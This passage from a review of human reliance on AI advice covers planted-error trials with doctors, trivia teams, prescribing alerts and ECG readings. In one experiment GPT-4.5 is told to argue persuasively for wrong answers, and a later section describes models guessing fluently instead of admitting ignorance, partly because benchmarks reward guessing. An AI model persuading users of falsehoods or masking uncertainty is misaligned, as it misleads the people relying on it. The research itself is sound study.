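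In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, so a typical doctor had about 25 untreated patients and could have learned from them that the drug was useless. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 for the two groups, when the right answer was 0 for both.

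The AI's labels caused only part of this error. The doctors overrated the drug by 47 points even for patients the AI had labelled as poor responders. People often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, even without an AI. The effect of the label is the difference between the two groups, about 20 points.

It is again unclear whether it mattered that the label came from an AI, because no group saw the same labels attributed to another source. The same researchers had found the same pattern earlier, when they ran the task with anonymous internet users and did not present the classification as an AI's. This fits the view that the effect is not specific to automation, but the two experiments also had different kinds of participants.

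Vinas and colleagues concede that following the AI may have been sensible. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, were not told whether anyone had validated the system, and had been trained to follow established classifications unless they had a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of their early decisions, but it is less convincing for the ratings they gave after 60 patients, when they had seen results of their own. Vinas and colleagues detected no relationship between how reliable doctors considered the AI and how closely their treatment decisions followed its labels, so asking doctors how much they trust a system may not identify those most at risk.

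### Error rates, real patients and rejected advice

These experiments planted errors far more often than a good system would make them. The AI was wrong on 30% of the main set of mammograms and on half of the cases in the misled group in Pakistan, and the patient labels carried no information. By comparison, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on almost 116,000 past mammograms. The system detected 54% of cancers, including some that only came to light later, and correctly cleared 94% of women without cancer. The published figures imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women, so the system was wrong on roughly 6% of mammograms, and nearly nine in ten of those errors were false alarms.

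Real error rates can be much higher than that. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening*, a review of older mammography systems, reports false positive rates from 11% to 72%, depending on the threshold for flagging an image. The GPT-4o assistant in the Spanish simulation was wrong in 98 of 260 consultations, although the researchers had picked difficult cases and GPT-4o is well behind current models.

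It's hard to say which way a high error rate biases the results. Doctors who catch several mistakes may become more careful, in which case the experiments understate how readily people accept a rare error from a system that is nearly always right. Van den Berge and colleagues looked for this kind of effect and found that trainees who had just seen four right suggestions were no more likely to accept wrong ones than trainees who saw the wrong ones first. But four cases are too few to show how doctors would respond after months of reliable suggestions.

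The setting could also bias the results either way. No patient depended on the answers, and a doctor might check more carefully if one did. But a doctor on a busy ward may have less time to check than doctors had in the Pakistani trial, which allowed 75 minutes for six cases. The experiments also leave out the second readers and further tests that can catch a mistake in a hospital before it does harm.

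Correct advice that doctors reject gets little attention in these experiments, which is their most serious gap for understanding assisted underperformance. If the inexperienced mammogram readers kept their habits but worked with an AI that was wrong on 6% of cases instead of 30%, they would score about 76%, 18 points below the AI. Almost all of the loss would come from correct suggestions they didn't follow. Overreliance would barely affect the average, though it could still matter a great deal to a woman whose cancer they missed. Real readers would probably adapt to a better system, so this is only an illustration, but a high planted error rate can make overreliance look like the main mistake when, with a more accurate AI, rejecting correct advice would lower average accuracy more.

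Recording each doctor's first and final answers shows both when they accept wrong advice and when they reject right advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience* did this for 1,300 readings of ear images with a real AI. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 readings. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these and were wrong in only 16. They rejected the AI's answer in the other 104 and were wrong in 71. The AI may also have been wrong in some of those 71, so the clinicians rejected at most 71 right answers. Across all the readings, the clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's output and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, their first answer had agreed with the AI's, so following its advice can't explain the change.

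## Question-answering experiments on whether users learn when to trust a model

Planted-error experiments with doctors mostly measure how often people follow wrong advice. Cameron Jones and colleagues instead tested whether people learn from experience which advice to follow, in four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They preregistered all four, recording their predictions and planned analyses before analysing any data.

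Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and participants in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

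Each participant then discussed five of the questions for up to five minutes each with an adviser, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model. The researchers assigned it an answer, right or wrong, and told it to argue for that answer as persuasively as it could. Over the first four questions it was always right, always wrong or right half the time. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

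The table shows how many participants switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question. The fourth experiment used GPT-5.

| Experiment | Feedback | Participant's first answer | AI always right before | AI half right before | AI always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Confident and right | 67% | – | 21% |
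| 3 | No | Confident and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | Confident, right half the time | 90% | 55% | – |

The AI's record made a clear difference only when people got feedback. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times out of four persuaded 48% of participants to give up a right answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% for a model that had always been right. That gap could easily be chance, so the result shows only that people couldn't tell the two models apart well enough to act on the difference, not that they preferred the worse one.

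Feedback didn't reliably stop people from following a bad adviser when they were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, 61% switched to the answer of an adviser they had just seen fail four times in a row. Participants earned nothing for being right and had only five short conversations, so people with more at stake or more practice might do better. They would still need feedback, which people with medical questions may never get. Whether an attacker would get it depends on the kind of misuse.

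### How a good record can mislead

In the third experiment, everyone had answered the fifth question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Those who had learned to trust it finished with 33% accuracy on that question, compared with 79% for those who had learned to distrust it. The 67% in this experiment therefore doesn't mean that people did well by trusting a good model.

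The first group's deference to the helpful adviser at the third disagreement was reasonable, even though it was overreliance. The adviser had already disagreed with them twice on questions they had answered confidently, and feedback had shown that the group was wrong both times. An adviser's record can teach people how far to trust it in general, but they have to judge the answer itself to catch one wrong answer from a good adviser.

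People can tell true answers from false ones to some extent, since they are sometimes harder to persuade of a false answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the truth of the AI's answer was independent of its record. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. The gap was about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

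The truth therefore helped people least where they most needed help. Participants' confidence was also a poor sign of what they knew. They were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those high-confidence answers were wrong.

Some of the advantage may have come from GPT-4.5 conceding the argument. Nearly all of its concessions came when it was defending a false answer. On the sourdough question, it conceded in 54% of the conversations where it had to argue for day 5. When conversations with a concession were excluded, the overall advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. But excluding them may understate the advantage, because a participant who argued well could have forced the concession.

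Noticing a false claim also did little to make people distrust the adviser. In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but then followed both about equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

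### Bare hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, half of the participants had no conversation with the AI and saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched answers, compared with 42% of those who had talked to the AI. Among those given feedback, the hint still persuaded more people when its source had always been right (25%) than when it had always been wrong (6%). People apparently don't need to talk with a source to learn how often it is right.

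The explanations made right answers more persuasive and, to a lesser extent, wrong ones. On the first four questions, without feedback, 25% of people switched to a right answer after a bare hint and 81% after a conversation. For wrong answers, the figures were 32% and 48%. Users who read the AI's reasoning are thus better able to tell right answers from wrong ones than users who see only its answer, but they are also more likely to accept a wrong answer.

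The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for an assigned answer. People ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, before it had any record, the AI persuaded 83% of them and the humans persuaded 50%. A perfect record helped the AI far more than it helped the humans. On the last question, human advisers who had always been right persuaded 51% and those who had been right half the time persuaded 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

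Being labelled an AI probably doesn't explain the AI's lead, because the researchers called every adviser just "an advisor". Almost everyone who talked to the AI guessed what it was, but about half of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI, and they were about as likely to be persuaded as the other half. The messages themselves are a better explanation. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and when it was defending a right answer, it made false statements in only 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for the human advisers. One person, for example, wrote that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". The human advisers knew no more about the questions than the people they were advising, so the experiment shows that people trust an AI more than an amateur, but not necessarily more than a physicist.

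In all four experiments, people started with high trust in the AI and adjusted mainly by trusting it less after seeing it fail.

### Quiz players who could silence the AI

The trivia tournament run by Gor and colleagues gave people more time to learn. Its 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems over several rounds and could see which systems answered correctly. In one part of each game, a moderator read clues aloud, from hard to easy, and any player or AI could interrupt with an answer. If the answer was wrong, the team could lose five points and be shut out of the question. The AIs were wrong on 29.4% of their interruptions, compared with 20.0% for people, so a team could gain by muting an AI teammate for the rest of the game.

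Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. They captured 79% of the points available to someone who knew in advance how each AI would perform. Teams muted the AI too late in 73% of cases, too early in 18% and at the best moment in 9%. The early decisions were the larger mistakes, averaging almost ten questions too soon in rounds of 20. One strong team muted so readily that it lost points overall.

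Late muting fits with trust that starts high and falls after errors. Some late muting was unavoidable, because nobody can know that an AI will do badly before it does. The estimates also depend on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. For example, if an AI interrupts early with a wrong answer, no one can say whether a human teammate would have got the question right.

In the other part of the game, teams gave their own answer before seeing their two AI teammates' answers. When the players were wrong and an AI was right, they failed to adopt its answer only 3.9% of the time. They gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one 1.7% of the time. These error rates are far lower than those in the medical experiments, or in the ten datasets where people adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time.

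One likely reason is that players can check an answer against the clues in a quiz question. A player who can't think of a name may still recognise that it fits once someone suggests it. The players also had little reason to defend a first answer they didn't believe in. In about half of the cases, they had no answer or weren't confident in it, and they then took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases.

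The teams also improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, the teams picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% by the end, and their share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18%. The rounds had different themes, so easier questions may account for part of the change. But the players also chose their AI teammates roughly in order of how well the systems performed, although they knew nothing about them at the start. Being good at trivia didn't make a team good at using AI. One strong team rejected too many of the AIs' answers, and one weak team accepted too many.

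When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams still abandoned a correct answer of their own more than 10% of the time, about six times the usual rate. Two systems built on similar models can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Current models can fail at tasks a person finds easy while succeeding at hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to this, using diagrams instead of questions. In the study, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of them, choosing either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

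Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more, because such errors make a tool seem less predictable.

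The small response to errors is more striking. If the tool kept succeeding as often as it had in the demonstration, a chance to use it was worth about 45, 35 or 25 cents. That value fell by 20 cents from the best tool to the worst, while bids fell by only six. People also underbid most for the best tool, which looks like underreliance. But participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own ability, or they may have disliked gambling. We also can't tell from the average bids whether anyone learned which diagrams the tool was good at, which they would need to know to use an uneven tool well.

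### A second answer to compare

Another way to help people judge an answer is to show them an alternative. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. On questions where the model's confidence was low, people saw its top two answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, which was lower by less than one question.

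The model was right on only 46 of the 122 questions, but the 17.4-point rise on those questions accounted for about two thirds of the total gain. The 5.3-point rise on the rest was not statistically significant. People benefited mostly by adopting the model's right answers rather than by catching its wrong ones.

The researchers interpret this as overreliance, and some of their observations support this. People tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. On tedious tasks, they used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it. But on the questions the model got wrong, its answers didn't lower people's accuracy on average. Those questions may have been hard for everyone. In the larger set they came from, people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. And with just 76 questions in this group, a real gain of five points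 could easily have gone undetected.

### How often current models guess

A model could help users judge when to trust it by admitting when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures how often models do this by asking difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, is what the firm calls its hallucination rate.

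Leading models differ widely on this measure. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the rate in autumn 2026 was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (covered in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Yet Astra came second on the same test for the share of questions answered correctly. A model with a high rate can therefore know a lot, but it usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

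The rate differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 54. Combined with its 11% rate, that means it gets about 59 of every 100 questions right and 5 wrong, and leaves the other 36 unanswered or partly answered. About one in 14 of its full answers is wrong. A model that knew as much but guessed at Astra's rate would also get 59 right, but it would get about 24 wrong, so nearly three in ten of its full answers would be wrong. Both models would have the same model-alone score if researchers counted only right answers, but the second would be much harder to use.

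A user of the cautious model knows which 36 questions to look up elsewhere, while a user of the other model has to find 24 wrong answers among 83 that look alike. Anyone can act on "I don't know" without knowing the subject or waiting for feedback. When the model makes a fluent guess instead, the user loses that cue and sees a specific name or date with a plausible explanation.

Human advisers often give such cues without meaning to. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to date historical events with help from advisers, who gave a range of years as well as a best guess. People learned whose advice was good even without feedback, possibly because a very wide range shows that an adviser knows little. The advisers in the 2026 experiments gave no ranges, and could make a wrong answer sound reasonable by arguing for it.

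Models guess partly because of how developers test them. Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that most tests reward right answers and don't penalise wrong ones, so a model can only gain by guessing when it doesn't know. When the firm launched its own test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The leading models now give far more right answers than wrong ones, even though the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

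These rates come from deliberately difficult questions, so they overstate how often the model will guess when a user asks ordinary ones. Developers' own figures can be much lower. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model, then changed it to 2% later the same day. A user who read only that announcement would learn little about how the model responds to questions it can't answer correctly.

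## Comparisons of novices and experts

Experts should find wrong answers easier to spot, so novices might overrely on AI more than experts do. The evidence partly supports this, but people can follow wrong advice either because they have poor *discrimination* (they can't tell right outputs from wrong ones) or because they have a high *readiness to accept* (they tend to go along with the AI whether it is right or wrong).

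### Better judgement and a lower score

The table gives invented acceptance rates for a novice and an expert answering yes-or-no questions, and the scores calculated from those rates using the formula for two-option tasks.

| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Score with a 60% accurate model | Score with a 90% accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 95% | 85% | 63% | 87% |
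| Expert | 80% | 40% | 72% | 78% |

The expert is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, accepting right answers twice as often as wrong ones, while the novice accepts nearly everything. The expert scores nine points higher than the novice with the weaker model but nine points lower with the stronger one. Out of 100 answers from the stronger model, the expert corrects six of the ten wrong ones but rejects 18 of the 90 right ones. The novice corrects only one or two of the wrong answers and rejects four or five of the right ones. The expert and the novice score the same when the model is 75% accurate.

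Rejecting a right answer does less harm to an expert on open questions, because they may reach the same answer by themselves. Suppose an expert does so for 70% of the right answers they reject, and finds the right answer for 40% of the wrong ones they reject. If a novice's rates are 10% and 5%, the expert scores 87% with the stronger model and the novice 86%. Expertise can make up for too much caution, but only on questions the expert could have answered unaided.

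### Chest X-rays, skin lesions and ear infections

In the experiment where they attributed the same advice to an AI or a radiologist, Gaube and colleagues also compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw six cases with right advice and two with wrong advice.

The radiologists were better than the other doctors at recognising bad advice. The gap between their ratings of right and wrong advice was two and a half times as large. But their diagnoses were 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, about the same as the 38-point difference for the other doctors. The published figures imply that the radiologists still got about half of the wrong-advice cases right, compared with 38% for the others.

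Among the less specialised doctors, 42% misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, compared with 28% of the radiologists. These figures don't show how many doctors habitually follow bad advice, because two cases are very few and some doctors may have misdiagnosed a hard case even without the advice.

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, mostly dermatologists and dermatology trainees. Participants chose among seven diagnoses for pictures of skin lesions, first alone and then with an image classifier that was right about 80% of the time. When the classifier gave a probability for each diagnosis, participants' average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

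The least experienced participants changed 26% of their diagnoses and the experts changed 15%. Novices were wrong more often to begin with, so they would have disagreed with a good classifier more often and could have changed more diagnoses without being readier to accept advice. Participants' responses to these disagreements are better evidence of that readiness. Experts switched to the classifier's diagnosis in 54% of disagreements when they were unsure of their own, but in 30% when they were confident. The least experienced tended to switch even when they were confident.

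The experts' selectiveness served them well. When they were unsure, the classifier raised their accuracy by 13 points. When they were confident, they were usually right, and the classifier made no measurable difference. Tschandl and colleagues inferred confidence from how quickly people answered, which is a rough measure. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, AI predictions made confident radiologists worse. Tschandl and colleagues also found that a faulty system misled people at every level of experience. When they altered the classifier's probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis wherever it had been right, a median gain of 9.5 points became a median loss of 6.3. Wrong suggestions likewise misled even the most experienced mammogram readers, though less than the others.

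In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), medical students and primary care doctors diagnosed ear infections with a made-up AI that was right 86% of the time. The students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely both to follow the AI when it was wrong and to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. If they had only been more willing to accept advice, they would have made the second mistake less often, so making both more often is a sign that they were worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

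### Written explanations and lay people

Lay people have even less knowledge to help them judge an answer. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 623 lay people a short lesson on melanoma, then asked them to classify 12 photographs as melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI classifier was right on ten of them and wrong on two. Some participants saw only the classifier's answer and confidence. Others also saw heat maps, similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images.

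The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis and asked it to explain the reasons for it, so it justified wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, which a lay person might not know.

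The table shows how the AI changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Answer with written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answers but no better at telling which ones were right. This still raised their overall accuracy, because the AI was right on five photographs out of six. At these acceptance rates, the explanations would lower accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. Across all versions of the display, people with the AI averaged 76%, but they would have scored 83% by always copying its answers.

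The effect on confidence is more worrying, since someone who is sure that a melanoma is harmless may not see a doctor. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that people were more confident in their wrong answers when they had the written explanations. Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the explanation against their training, while novices use it to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

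Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, whose accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong. This is weak evidence that doctors resist bad advice, because these doctors' accuracy had little room to fall. They had a much harder task, naming the disease in a photograph without a short list of options, and their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI.

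The doctors also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but only 33% of the doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right with its help. When any of their three listed diagnoses could count, their accuracy rose from 16% to about 60%. Many apparently added the AI's answer to their list without putting it first. This would matter less in a clinic than in a score based on first choices, because a doctor can order tests for a second or third possibility.

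A fairer comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. Xu and colleagues counted people as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. After statistical adjustment, the share of students who were deferential was about seven percentage points higher than the share of doctors, with a confidence interval from just above zero to 13. This may overstate the difference in deference, because the measure also counts people who would have missed the cases the AI got wrong even without seeing its answer, and more students than doctors would have missed them because students know less.

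### Seniority and the size of the gain

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, tested whether senior doctors benefit less from a language model. They asked 27 intermediate and 15 senior orthopaedic doctors to diagnose 40 written cases, each describing a different rare disease. The doctors then saw a model's main diagnosis and five alternatives for each case, and answered again. The model's main diagnosis was right in 90% of cases.

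| Doctors | Alone | With the model | Gain | Shortfall from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 42% | 69% | 27 points | 21 points |
| Senior | 59% | 83% | 25 points | 7 points |

The gains were similar, and the difference between the groups was not significant (P = 0.10), but the study included so few senior doctors that it could easily have missed a real difference. No group answered again without the model, so part of both gains may also have come from seeing the cases twice on the same day.

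When using the model, the intermediate doctors fell much further short of its accuracy than the senior doctors did, although it was far more accurate than either group alone. In at least a fifth of their cases, the intermediate doctors ended with a wrong diagnosis when the model had given the right one. Less experienced people can therefore make more errors by rejecting good advice, as well as by accepting bad advice. The senior doctors may have been better at recognising a right diagnosis, or may have needed the model for fewer cases.

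In Hayden, Blanco and colleagues' *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy did not change, so the students noticed its influence but apparently not whether it had helped. The weakest students gained most, but this would happen even if everyone deferred to the chatbot equally, since they had the most room to improve. The study did not include experienced doctors for comparison.

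Novices often gain more from AI assistance than experts do, but in many studies they don't. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports that with help from a skin-cancer model, accuracy rose by 17% among the least competent clinicians, 12% among the middle group and 6% among the most competent. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found nine studies in which experts and non-experts gained about equally, six in which non-experts gained more and two in which experts did. An earlier version of the review counted four studies in which experts followed AI recommendations less often than novices, and seven that found no clear relationship between expertise and following recommendations.

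### People who overrate their own skill

Some people reject advice as if they were experts, but lack the knowledge to justify it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied this with 249 people recruited online, who answered multiple-choice logic questions. After each answer, participants saw an AI's choice and could change their own. The AI was right on four of the first six questions. Participants then estimated how many of the six they had got right.

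| Estimate of own score | Switched to the AI when they disagreed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 32% | 45% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Too low | 50% | 72% |

The AI alone scored 67%, 22 points higher than people who overrated themselves. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, these people ended up with the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 58% for people who rated themselves accurately. They were no better at resisting bad advice. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 41% for the accurate group, though this difference was not statistically significant.

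He and colleagues conclude that overrating oneself leads to underreliance, but underreliance could also have caused the overrating. People estimated their scores after seeing the AI's advice, and the researchers defined overrating as an estimate above the actual score. Rejecting good advice lowered a person's score, which made the same estimate more likely to be too high. For example, someone who guessed "four right" after taking good advice might have been accurate, but would have overrated themselves if they had ignored the advice and scored lower.

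In one study, researchers tried to correct people's self-estimates by giving half of the participants four practice questions with the right answers and explanations of their mistakes. Those who had overrated themselves then estimated their scores more accurately and became somewhat better at choosing when to switch to the AI's answer, but their rate of switching rose only from 31% to 36%, which could be due to chance. The accuracy of people who had underrated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. Both changes could partly reflect luck evening out, since the researchers had sorted people by their results on just six questions.

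### When experts lose more

Experts can lose more than novices if the model is better than they are and they reject many of its right answers. Logg and colleagues' experienced forecasters are one example. Another comes from *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 22 doctors watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. With and without an AI, they judged whether each video showed early signs of cancer. The table uses the study's published counts.

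| | 18 non-experts | 4 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Took the AI's right answer after being wrong alone | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Took the AI's wrong answer after being right alone | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Accuracy alone | 68% | 71% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 75% | 74% |

The AI was right in 85% of these readings. The experts were more accurate than the non-experts at first but lost that advantage, because they accepted fewer of the AI's right answers and were hardly better at rejecting its wrong ones. When the researchers asked doctors why they had disregarded the AI, the doctors often could say only that it didn't feel right. Four experts are too few to represent experts in general, but the example shows that experience can make people more reluctant to accept advice without making them better at judging it.

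More often, experts seem to be good at telling right AI advice from wrong but reluctant to accept it. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) describes a study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied more on right advice than on wrong, but relied little on the AI overall. In the 2026 paper's own study, a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The two groups had different tasks, so the difference may not be due to expertise.

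Specialists who are less ready to accept AI advice can miss more cases than less specialised colleagues but raise fewer false alarms. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026) reports that AI raised the share of cancers that generalists detected from 64.6% to 92.5%, and the share that expert dermatologists detected from 84.2% to 86.3%. With AI, the generalists detected more cancers than the experts, but they also raised more false alarms than before, while the experts did not. Which group did better depends on how many unnecessary biopsies are worth accepting to find one more cancer.

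Novices are most likely to lose more than experts when the model makes frequent mistakes that a trained person can recognise. Xu and colleagues found that people did better than the AI mainly on images with atypical symptoms or unexpected features, while the AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle. An expert's scepticism helps with the first kind of image but may cause errors on the second. Novices can also lose more with an excellent model if they fail to recognise its right answers, as the intermediate orthopaedic doctors did.

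Experts would lose more than novices only if the model were much more accurate than they are and they kept overruling it on questions they can't reliably answer themselves. Few studies have shown experts doing worse than novices in these conditions, and in Li and colleagues' experiment the senior doctors still did better. Even so, an expert's scepticism helps less when the model is better, and novices who know almost nothing about a subject, like those given hard biology questions, have little accuracy to lose by accepting more of its answers.

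## Records from AI and decision support in everyday use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the cases and nobody was harmed by a wrong answer. Hospital and court records show what people do with computer advice when they are busy and a patient or a client depends on the result. Many of these records are about older software that follows fixed rules, because hospitals have used it for decades.

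### Prescribing alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software checks the order against facts such as the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function, and shows a warning if it finds a conflict. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these decisions and found average override rates from 46% to 96%.

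Many of the overrides were right, so the underreliance is less extreme than it looks. When pharmacists, doctors or nurses checked overrides against patients' records, they judged between 29% and 100% of them justified, depending on the study. The lowest figure comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, where only 85 of 289 overridden kidney warnings were safe to ignore. For allergy warnings, the share was at least 63% in every study that measured it. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs, and all five found more of it after unjustified overrides.

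In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 alerts from a Seoul hospital's emergency department, checking the alerts as well as the overrides.

| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it | Reviewers couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert was relevant to the patient | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert was not relevant | 8 | 340 | 6 |

The doctors accepted 46% of the relevant alerts and about 2% of the irrelevant ones, so they distinguished good advice from bad far better than people in most of the experiments. Reviewers approved of their response in 353 cases, whereas a doctor who obeyed every alert would have been right in 28. But the doctors still overrode more than half of the relevant alerts. Park and colleagues suggest that the doctors had got into the habit of overriding alerts because so many were irrelevant. Parasuraman and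 Riley explained much of the disuse of alarms in the same way.

The exact rates are uncertain because Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors often override, and because the reviewers agreed only modestly on which responses were right before they discussed them. The study also showed that computer logs can understate how often doctors override alerts. The log recorded doctors as having followed 182 of the 382 alerts, but in at least 155 of those cases they ordered the same drug again within 48 hours.

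An override can be justified even if the doctor hardly read the alert. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) counted 101,492 allergy alerts at an Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, so most of these overrides were probably safe. But prescribers also overrode 98.8% of alerts when the patient had no record of receiving the drug, and 98.5% when the listed reaction was potentially life-threatening. These rates should have differed more if prescribers had been weighing each alert. Doctors at the hospital said they often expect an alert and pick a meaningless reason to dismiss it.

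Doctors can be more selective when alerts are more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings based on a genetic test of how quickly the patient breaks down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of these warnings. Calculated from the published counts, the rate was 96% when the patient had no earlier record of taking such painkillers and 40% when the patient had one.

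### Wrong readings of electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and most ECG machines print a suggested interpretation. One common finding is atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which reduce clotting but can cause serious bleeding.

In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) re-examined 988 ECGs from Swedish health centres on which the computer had reported atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm. The computer was wrong on 89. The family doctor's interpretation was available for 77 of these, and in 36 (47%) the doctor had accepted the error. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they didn't need, though none had a major bleed on record. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist,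 who corrected the reading every time.

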